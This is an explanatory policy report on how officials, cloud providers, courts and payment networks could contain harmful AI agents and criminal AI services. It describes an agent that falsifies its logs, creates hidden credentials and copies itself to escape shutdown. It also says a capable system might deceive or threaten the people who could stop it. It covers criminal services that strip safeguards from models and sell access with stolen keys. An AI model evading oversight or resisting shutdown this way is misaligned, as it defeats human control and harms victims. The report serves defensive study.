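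Microsoft therefore needed journalists to tell it how a customer was using its cloud. Amazon's case was broadly similar, since its warning about Fable 5 came from researchers testing the model rather than from watching customers use it. This is unlikely to change much because customers want privacy. Providers will usually be better at cutting off a customer someone else has identified than at finding one who is causing harm.

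### Heim and colleagues' case for using providers as intermediaries

Governments already make private companies enforce some rules on their customers. Airlines have to check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and banks have to keep records and help block illicit payments. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers should have similar duties for the most advanced AI, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power and mostly get it from a few large companies.

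Under one proposal, providers would protect models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check customers' identities and some facts about their work, and restrict customers who break the rules. The proposal's examples of this last role include disabling an AI system that spreads from computer to computer like a worm.

Record keeping by cloud providers would probably do the most to speed up containment. If investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, they could get a name from the provider's records the same day, whereas Hugging Face waited at least a week for one. But the name might not be the attacker's. In the Hugging Face attack, Modal's records would have led investigators first to another victim, the customer whose application the agents had taken over.

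The bigger difficulty is that a harmful agent can cost far less to run than the workloads this scheme targets. Heim and colleagues designed it around customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the burden off everyone else. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips and takes about seven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A criminal group running a few dozen agents would not show up in the records, unlike a company that needs many of these servers to serve millions of people.

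Heim and colleagues acknowledge other unsolved problems, such as customers disguising their work as something else. A customer could also split a large job among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which protects data from the provider while it is in use, might eventually let customers prove facts about their models without revealing the models themselves. That could help honest developers show that they follow the rules, but a criminal would have no reason to take part unless every provider required it.

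### Identity checks and remote access in US law

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Trump left in place his own January 2021 order, which also called for identity checks, to combat foreign hackers, so the department could still complete a rule. Unless it does, providers decide for themselves how closely to check foreign customers' identities.

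Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who use as much computing power as the leading developers. This would not have helped Microsoft with the Israeli unit or Nayara, because it already knew who they were. Identity checks help officials find the person responsible for a machine, but they are less effective against someone who uses a front company or hijacks a real customer's account.

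US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in another country over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such remote use much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but at that point it still needed the Senate's approval. If the bill became law, the department would have a clearer basis for ordering a provider to cut off a foreign customer. The law would not help against an American customer, or against a customer the provider did not know was foreign.

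### The Brown University ladder

The measures described so far require a provider that is willing to act. In an October 2026 paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues examined what American officials could do if the companies involved were unwilling or unable to act during a loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They ordered the possible responses so that the least precise and most costly came last.

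| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
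| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | Officials have to reach many companies, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

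The early steps have failed in practice. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved or which credentials they held.

According to Colgan and colleagues, officials might need the last step for four reasons: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These can't be assumed to be independent, because a capable system could cause all four on purpose by deceiving or threatening the people who might shut it down. If they were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, all four would happen together once in 10,000 cases, but the true figure could be much higher.

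The paper's scenario of an agent that falsifies its logs shows how the steps could fail. In it, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

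The original developer cannot shut the agent down, because the developer's licence restricts what the firm may build but gives no control over the firm's machines. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. The firm would presumably want to stop the agent, but false logs hide the problem from it. An identity check on the firm would have found nothing wrong.

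In this scenario, the data centre's operator looks like the best person to call, because it could cut electricity to the firm's machines and leave every other tenant running. But it would be cutting off a paying customer whose own records looked clean, because strangers asked it to, and the customer might sue. The operator might reasonably ask for a court order first. If the agent had broken into 300 organisations in four weeks and kept up that pace, it would break into about 75 more during a week's wait.

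The authors chose a moderately dangerous system on machines that investigators could identify. They expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their argument for a power cut therefore applies to a fairly narrow range of cases, in which the operator can't easily stop the agent and the agent can't escape before the electricity goes off.

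### Why cutting grid power might not stop a data centre

Existing electricity law does not cover the emergency that Colgan and colleagues describe. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the law was not written for a building whose computers might suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. The article suggests that officials could eventually get a court order, but an agent might copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Britain's government has refused to create a specific power to shut down data centres.

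American officials sometimes intervene in data centres' electricity supply to protect the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026). The computers could keep running on generator power.

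Even control over data centres' electricity is disputed. PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed in August to make data centres switch to backup power when supplies ran dangerously low. It said it had no authority at the time to curtail their electricity and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report reposted on Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

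A lawful order might still fail because backup power can keep data centres running after they lose their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened. The region that PJM serves has had at least three similar events since 2024.

The first was in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, when a surge protector on a high-voltage line failed. The failure disturbed supply for only milliseconds at a time, but 60 data centres automatically switched to backup power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review Large Load Loss* that demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts and that the customers' own equipment had caused the drop. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres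 at about 70 and reports that roughly 40 in Virginia did the same in February 2025, after another line malfunctioned.

The third event, on 22 July 2026, was far larger. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power at 07:56, the biggest such transfer PJM had ever experienced. PJM explains that it happened in two waves, because the voltage rose when the first data centres left the grid and this drove others off as well.

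When a data centre loses grid power, batteries run it until its generators start, and the generators run until their fuel is gone. If a site had enough fuel for two days, the agent could keep running for up to 48 hours after officials cut the grid connection, and it might notice the change and start copying itself. Officials could stop fuel deliveries or order the operator to turn off the generators, but an operator who would obey that order would probably have agreed to turn off the computers, which would have been quicker. Cutting grid power therefore does little against an operator who refuses to help, unless police are ready to enter the building.

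The Virginia events also suggest that utilities would have to be careful about disconnecting several large sites at once. In February 2025, demand fell so suddenly that the grid operator had to act quickly to avoid potentially serious damage. Disconnecting one site would be much safer, but would help only if the agent ran nowhere else.

Some future data centres may have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas that would run on its own gas-fired power. Thirty miles away, Microsoft is developing another of about 2 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron. To cut the power to such sites, officials would have to persuade or compel the companies to do it, or stop the gas supply.

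### Large providers, small hosts and private machines

The largest AI systems are easier to stop because a few companies dominate the cloud market. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was done at, or in partnership with, a small group of the largest cloud providers. Officials can get to know so few companies in advance. These providers also have staff on duty at all hours, and AWS took Fable 5 down in every region on the evening the order arrived.

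But a provider might hesitate to cut off a developer whose success it profits from, or to report a problem with a model it runs itself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a close partnership with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues say the rules should therefore also cover computing power that an AI company supplies to itself. Otherwise a company could avoid checks by not counting itself as a customer.

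Smaller hosts are harder for a government to work with because there are more of them and they may have no one available at night to deal with an urgent request. A suspended customer with its own copy of the model's weights could also move to one of them and start again within hours, so officials would have to warn other hosts about the model and the people running it. Officials would need enough evidence to avoid blacklisting an innocent company.

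If the host is abroad, officials also need its government's help or another way to put pressure on it. Heim and colleagues warn that strict oversight in one country could push AI work into countries with laxer rules, so they think their scheme depends on many governments adopting it. They add that foreign governments may be reluctant to buy from American providers that have enforcement duties. Nayara made a similar complaint, accusing Microsoft of applying European sanctions in India, where it said they had no force. Frequent suspensions could therefore drive away the foreign customers that American officials can now cut off.

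If people run a system on their own machines, no cloud provider can cut them off. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller and harder to spot than those that could have produced it. The eight-chip server in the earlier example draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower, so a utility would have no reason to notice it in an ordinary office. Investigators would have to find the building and get a warrant to enter it.

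Such a server is still expensive, but a criminal group can avoid buying one by stealing the credentials of a customer who pays for a hosted model.

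## Breaking up criminal AI services: Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Criminals can also sell the credentials they steal. A seller with working keys to a hosted model can charge other people to use it through the seller's website or chatbot, with the safeguards weakened or bypassed. The customers need little technical skill and never deal with the model's developer. Because they all depend on the same seller, closing one service can cut off hundreds or thousands of people.

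Microsoft has gone to court against at least two criminal AI services. One, which the company calls Storm-2139, ran on stolen keys. Another, EvilTokens, helped fraudsters exploit hacked email accounts. British police arrested two of its alleged operators in September 2026.

### Where the seller gets the model

Some sellers use stolen API keys. Others build a new front end (a wrapper) for a commercial model, or alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. The seller's method determines who can cut off access to the model.

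| Source of the model | Who can cut it off | What the seller can do next |
|---|---|---|
| API keys stolen from paying customers | The company hosting the model, by cancelling each key | Steal more keys |
| The seller's own accounts with a commercial model | The developer or reseller, by closing the accounts | Open new accounts or switch to a rival's model |
| An altered open-weight model | The firm that rents machines to the seller | Copy the file to another host |

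All these sellers need somewhere to advertise and a way to collect payments. Courts, payment firms and police can target these advertising and payment channels without knowing which model a service runs on.

### The stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team found that someone was using a customer's API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The key gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. Staff cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, Microsoft said in May 2025.

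Each API key is a string of 52 letters and numbers, and Azure treats anyone who sends it as the customer it belongs to. Customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group took keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images.

Cancelling stolen keys works only if the provider does it faster than the thieves find new ones. In a hypothetical case, a group finds four keys a week and the provider cancels each one after five days. The group then has about three working keys at any time, and its customers may not notice the cancellations. If the provider cancels each key after one day, the group averages fewer than one working key, and its service is often down.

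According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Storm-2139 consisted of creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one of the group's relay servers had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that some members also set up the software to work with Google's cloud and several other companies' AI services. Microsoft could not cancel keys that those companies had issued.

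Tracing the images to a model was easier than tracing the commands in the Hugging Face attack, which could have come from many models. Microsoft attaches a hidden label to images made with its AI. Investigators used these labels to identify the service that made many of the images, but couldn't use them to identify the people who had used it.

### The lawsuit and the website

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the filing date as 19 December 2024. Most of the suspected organisers lived outside the United States, but their service depended on American companies. Their main website used a ".org" address, and the organisation that manages all such addresses is in Reston, Virginia. Their software also saved images to an AWS computer in Virginia. Microsoft argued that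 these links gave the court jurisdiction.

The court let Microsoft seize the website and kept the case secret until 10 January 2025. The secrecy presumably stopped the group from moving its tools before the seizure, whereas Israel's Unit 8200 had warning and moved its data. The seizure also helped Microsoft investigate. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings these cases, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the website would provide evidence about who ran the operation and how they made money from it.

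When the court papers became public, members of the group began guessing at the unnamed defendants' identities in online channels that Microsoft was watching. Some published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. The day after the case became public, one person wrote offering to identify someone known as "Drago", who they said was selling access to Azure.

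On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It listed "Drago" as one defendant's alias. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of the two, who lived in Illinois. In May it said it was referring other people to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

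There has been no public sign of an arrest or a final judgment since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's takedowns through June 2026, mentions neither for Storm-2139, although it reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases. An American court would also find it hard to make someone in Iran pay damages.

Microsoft says it broke up the system and cut off the group's income. The members' panic is good evidence that the lawsuit frightened them, but it does not show how many stopped. Anyone who had already downloaded the software could keep it and try it with another stolen key. Schneier on Security welcomed the lawsuit but was "not sure this will matter in the end".

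About five months passed between the discovery of the first stolen key and the lawsuit, and Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent much of that time investigating. The company could cancel a key itself within moments of identifying it, but it needed a court order to take over a website it did not own.

### Anthropic's ten-day investigation

Anthropic dealt with a better-resourced group in much less time, because the attackers held accounts on its own service. In mid-September 2025 it detected people using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and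 Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had broken into a handful of them.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It did not need a court order to close accounts on its own service.

Banning accounts one at a time may alert attackers, so investigators sometimes prefer to wait until they have found every account and close them all together. But Claude was doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work in this campaign, at times making several requests a second. In one example, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, while the human operator spent no more than 20 minutes. At that pace, leaving known accounts open for another week could have allowed much more theft, so Anthropic was probably right not to wait.

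The bans stopped the attackers from using Claude but did not remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had handed their access to these networks to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it could not tell whether the group continued with another company's model. The victims had to find and remove the intruders themselves, so Anthropic's warnings to them were at least as important as the bans.

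Anthropic's report mentions no arrests. If the group worked for the Chinese government, it would have little to fear from Chinese police. Authorities in other countries could still help by warning other possible victims and sharing intelligence that a private company would not have.

Developers mostly impose these bans under their own policies. In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft promised to disrupt malicious groups that it detected using its AI services, for example by disabling their accounts. Such a promise does little unless the company keeps looking for abuse even when that becomes expensive.

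### WormGPT and its successors

Bans don't work against a seller who runs an open-weight model. WormGPT, one of the first widely publicised criminal chatbots, went on sale in 2023 and ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Publicity led the seller to close it that August, without a court order or a ban, shortly after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him in an article.

Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two newer services that used it. One was built on Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. xAI could close the accounts behind the first service, but Mistral could not recall copies of Mixtral that people had already downloaded, even if it took down the published weights.

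The market seems to have grown since then. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a surge in AI-powered crime tools on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. His source was Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware and so has a commercial interest in the threat.

### The EvilTokens arrests

Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, describes EvilTokens as a do-it-yourself phishing kit for attacking Microsoft Outlook accounts. Phishing means tricking people into giving up access to an account. The service appeared in February 2026, and criminals paid $1,500 to join and then $500 a month through the messaging app Telegram. Once a customer got into a mailbox, the service's chatbot searched it for people who handled payments and suggested whom to impersonate.

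Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 hacked inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). The service ran for about seven months, so it averaged roughly 1,700 hacked inboxes a month.

Microsoft reported EvilTokens to London's Metropolitan Police in August. On 18 September, officers searched two addresses and arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. Both were on bail when Microsoft announced the takedown four days later. The company believes other people may have helped run the service.

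With a US court's permission, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains (internet addresses) connected to the service. Health-ISAC, a non-profit that helps hospitals and other health organisations share security information, joined the lawsuit. EvilTokens used several companies' AI models, and Microsoft called OpenAI an important partner in the operation but would not name the other AI suppliers. If only one supplier had acted, the operators could perhaps have switched to another.

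Victims still had to secure their accounts after the takedown, because the phishing technique could leave a criminal with access to a mailbox even after its owner changed the password. Closing EvilTokens took away its customers' chatbot and control panel, but they could keep any access or information they had already copied elsewhere.

### Whether takedowns last

The evidence on how long the effects of takedowns last comes mostly from older kinds of online crime, and much of it comes from Microsoft, which wants its operations to look successful. Microsoft says that RedVDS, a service that rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters, lost over 95 per cent of its infrastructure after a takedown in January 2026. Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* repeats that figure and adds that other sellers closed or moved to private channels, which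 makes it harder for new customers to find them and for investigators to watch them.

Microsoft also measured a fall of about 60 per cent in sign-ups immediately after it acted against Storm-1152, a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts. This shows that the action worked at first, but not how long the effect lasted.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), an independent study by Anh Vu and colleagues, examined police seizures of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. More than half the sites in the first round of seizures returned, typically within a day. The returning sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, but the effect on the worldwide number of attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

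Criminal AI services could recover just as fast, because sellers can register a new website in minutes, and those using an altered open-weight model already have the file. Winning back customers may take longer, because buyers who have seen sellers inform on one another, as some members of Storm-2139 did, have good reason to worry about paying another seller. This is an inference from other markets, since nobody has published a comparable study of AI services.

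Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes how the company prepares for criminals to return, by tracking how they rebuild and removing their new websites. After Microsoft seized some 2,300 domains connected to the password-stealing program Lumma in May 2025, it kept the case open and added Lumma to an automated removal programme. In a case against a Chinese hacking group, an American court appointed a monitor who oversaw the removal of new websites until June 2025, three and a half years after the first seizure. Having a monitor saves time because Microsoft doesn't have to begin a new lawsuit whenever a website reappears.

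### What the courts and police added

Private firms did most of the detection in these cases. Microsoft found the stolen keys and gathered the evidence against both services, and Anthropic found the espionage campaign. The two companies could also cancel keys and close accounts without anyone else's permission.

The companies needed the courts to do what their own systems could not. Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* describes a Microsoft case from May 2026 against people accused of selling certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy. Microsoft alleges that two of them created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get the certificates. Microsoft could close the accounts itself, but only a court could order the people behind them to stop. The court granted a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the defendants, and Microsoft then asked for a preliminary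 injunction, which would last longer.

Only the police could make arrests, which may do more than a seizure to stop a seller from starting again. Nigerian police arrested people linked to a phishing service, RaccoonO365, about three months after Microsoft seized its websites. In Egypt, the operators of another, Fake ONNX, were sentenced to two to three years in prison, but not until 15 months after the takedown. Arrests depend on the suspects living where the police are willing to act, so the British suspects in the EvilTokens case were easier to reach than a defendant in Iran.

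This division of work also lets companies choose many of the targets. The action against EvilTokens was the Digital Crimes Unit's 40th court-authorised operation since 2008, an average of about two a year. Microsoft has most reason to sue when criminals abuse its products or attack its customers, and a seller who runs an altered open-weight model on private machines may do neither. No large AI company would then have an account to close or an obvious reason to pay for an investigation, so the police would have to find the seller themselves.

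## Cutting off payments, identities and credentials

A criminal who sells access to an altered model on private machines still has to get paid, and so does a legitimate business. Civitai is a website where people share image models and buy a currency called Buzz to generate pictures with them. In May 2025, the company that processed Civitai's card payments stopped serving it because of the content the site allowed. No court or regulator had ordered the cut-off.

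### How Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai (2025) wrote in October that payment processors had told it in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. Better moderation would not have satisfied them.

Civitai kept its adult content but tightened its rules in stages. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people. The processor still gave notice that it would leave on 23 May, then left a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025).

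On 22 May the company announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones such as fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) says other payment companies required this before they would continue talks. The ban addressed the most serious complaint about the site, that people used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. But the January ultimatum had covered all adult content, much of it presumably lawful.

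Civitai sold annual memberships and bulk packs of Buzz before the deadline, then turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, though some buyers may have left because of the new rules rather than the loss of card payments. Civitai Green had been a filtered view of the main site. In October the company made it a separate site without adult content, which takes cards through the processor Stripe. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, says that the adult content moved to its own address in April 2026 and that customers there can pay only in cryptocurrency.

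The processors got Civitai to change its rules within five months, and similar pressure led a rival, Tensor.Art, to restrict adult and celebrity models that July, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. Payment pressure can change the behavior of a business that wants to keep its card customers. But anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep running it for free, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded thousands of the models elsewhere.

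### Where a purchase can fail

An AI agent can read public web pages without an account, but it needs one for most other things. It needs a mail account to send email, a billing account to rent a server, and money to buy goods or hire a person. In each case it presents a credential to a company, which can reject the credential. The agents that broke into Hugging Face avoided being rejected by using passwords and keys that other people had left exposed.

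When a user asks an AI agent to buy a £90 train ticket by card, at least five parties could stop the purchase. The agent chooses a ticket on the railway's website and submits the card details. The railway's payment processor sends them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines the payment within seconds.

| Where the purchase stops | Who refuses it | Possible reason | What the agent can still try |
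|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The company running it | Suspicious instructions | Nothing, if the company stops the agent itself |
| Wallet or card | The user, through a limit set in advance | The ticket costs too much | A cheaper ticket or another card |
| Merchant | The railway | It cannot tell whose agent this is | Another ticket seller |
| Processor | The railway's payment company | The payment looks fraudulent | A seller with a different processor |
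| Bank | The bank that issued the card | The user has cancelled the card | An account at another bank |

Only the company running the agent can stop it completely. If a bank declines the agent's card, the agent still has its email, its files and any server it has already rented. The bank also sees little more than an amount and a merchant's name, so it can't tell a server rented for an attack from one rented for a school website. A payment block is therefore useful against an agent that is stealing money or buying what it needs to grow, but it does almost nothing to stop one that can cause harm without making payments.

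### How revocation works

Revocation means cancelling a credential before its owner would otherwise stop using it. A permanent key, like the ones Storm-2139 stole, works until somebody cancels it. A short-lived token has an expiry time written into it by the issuer, after which services refuse it and the agent has to ask the issuer for another. The issuer can cut the agent off by refusing to renew its tokens, and does not need to contact the services that accept them.

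A token usually works until it expires, even after the issuer revokes it. Services can prevent this by checking with the issuer at every request, but that slows them down, and they can't check tokens when the issuer is offline.

Certificates, which tie a cryptographic key to a person, website or program, often last much longer than tokens. An issuer can cancel one early by adding its serial number to a certificate revocation list, which it publishes at intervals. The list a service downloaded in the morning won't include a certificate that the issuer canceled at noon. Some software accepts a certificate when it can't reach the list.

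Revoking credentials is harder when an agent deals with many organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that, without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is void. Designers of decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for long-running agents. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites a draft internet standard for telling a service to cancel all of one user's tokens at once, but the draft was still unfinished in February 2026.

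A revocation list also contains only the credentials someone thought to include. A company usually starts from its records of what it gave the agent, which leave out passwords the agent found and accounts it opened for itself. The records can go out of date, too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments without anyone installing new software.

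*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's credential should automatically cancel every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents it has created to share the work. This would cancel access the agent had passed on, but not access it had gained with a password found in a public file. The paper also notes that, under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by the agent's deals with people who act in good faith and have not heard of the revocation.

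### One overlooked key

In a hypothetical case, an agent is sending fake invoices to a company's customers from a server that the company cannot identify. Its tokens expire after 15 minutes. At 14:00 the company tells the issuer to stop renewing them, but the agent renewed its email token at 13:59, so it can keep sending until 14:14. At four invoices a minute, it sends another 56. By 14:15 every token has expired, and the company's records list no valid credentials for the agent.

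Eight months earlier, though, an engineer had given the agent a permanent key to a second mailing service for a test and had not recorded the key. The agent switches to that service and keeps sending invoices at the same rate. The company finds out nine days later, when the bill arrives, and by then the agent has sent almost 52,000 more.

If the tokens had lasted five minutes instead of 15, the company would have cut off the first mail account ten minutes sooner. Finding the forgotten key at the start would have saved nine days. The company could also have asked all its suppliers to freeze its accounts, which would have disabled every key, including the forgotten one. Accounts are easier to list than keys because the finance department pays for them. But freezing them would also have stopped the company's other software that relied on those suppliers.

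### Identifiers for agents

If an online forum revokes a misbehaving agent's token, the agent can move to another forum whose staff know nothing about it. To prevent this, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier that the agent shows to every service it uses. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already suggested identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs.

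Each identifier would, like an aircraft's tail number, belong to one instance of a system, roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. It could link to the system's documentation, its past incidents and the agents it had created. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that gives film and shopping recommendations malfunctions and floods forums with spam. The forums block its identifier and report it to the company running it. The company sees several complaints about the same instance and can shut it down without affecting other users' instances.

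This works only if the identifier is hard to fake. An attacker might alter a real one in transit, invent a new one, or attach somebody else's to a different agent. Digital signatures can deal with much of this, but they don't help if an agent shows no identifier, and people who run their own agents could leave it out. Services could turn such agents away, but Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments and thought that agents without identifiers should still get access, perhaps with a cap on how much they can do. An identifier scheme would have helped Hugging Face in July only if the agents that broke in had shown their identifiers.

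*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. It proposes "identity binding", which ties an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, much as a number plate ties a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary. The paper also proposes a separate "agent channel" into each online service. If a malicious message began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that channel while people kept using the ordinary website.

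Agents would need a reason to use the separate channel. In early 2025 they struggled with websites designed for people, so a simpler route would have given them one. The paper warned that this advantage might not last, and it has probably shrunk since.

Outside payments, identifiers for AI agents are still mostly at the planning stage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem until a free service called Let's Encrypt began issuing security certificates automatically. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and certification, and the United States has started an initiative on standards for agents.

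### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

The card networks have moved faster, because shops need to tell a customer's agent from a bot testing stolen cards. Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent adds a digital signature to each request, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's public key. Visa runs the directory of those keys, according to *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco.

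Visa could presumably block an agent by deleting its key. Shops that check the directory would then stop recognising the agent, but they could still choose to serve it. The protocol identifies agents and does not move money, so deleting a key would not cancel the card.

Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can make payments. The cardholder then enrols the agent through their bank, which obtains a token that stands in for the card number. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* says that the network checks each purchase against the token's spending limit and permitted merchants before approving it. Eco adds that the cardholder can cancel the token in the bank's app, after which the next payment fails.

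A cardholder can block one agent's use of one card, and a bank could block that agent for all its customers. Only the card network could block an agent across every bank, presumably by withdrawing the agent's registration. For officials who need to act quickly, this would be much faster than contacting thousands of banks and shops.

Its effect would depend on how many agents pay this way. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). One partnership, announced in June, covers purchases through OpenAI's products (PYMNTS's *Visa Launches AI and Stablecoin Tools to Power Agentic Commerce*, 2026). AlgeriaTech's *The Infrastructure Problem Behind AI Shopping* reports that Mastercard's agent payments went live in South-East Asia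 during the year. These are mostly well-known companies that would respond if a government contacted them, even without a payment cutoff.

### Ways round a block

An agent with cryptocurrency can pay without a card, because anyone who holds the private key to a wallet can send money from it without a bank's approval. Officials still have some leverage, because exchanges can refuse to convert the money, and the issuers of some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) can freeze them. Civitai's loss of buyers suggests that cryptocurrency is a poor substitute for cards when a business has thousands of casual customers. It would cause little inconvenience for an agent that buys only computing power, from a few sellers who accept it.

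Agents can also borrow a human identity. If a user hands over a password and an ordinary card number, the agent's purchases look like the user's own. An agent with money could pay somebody to open an account for it. Chan and colleagues thought users might hesitate to lend an agent's identifier, because the borrower could ruin its reputation. But somebody could use an identifier to buy goods and then pass them on. They compare this to buying alcohol for minors and consider it difficult to track or prevent.

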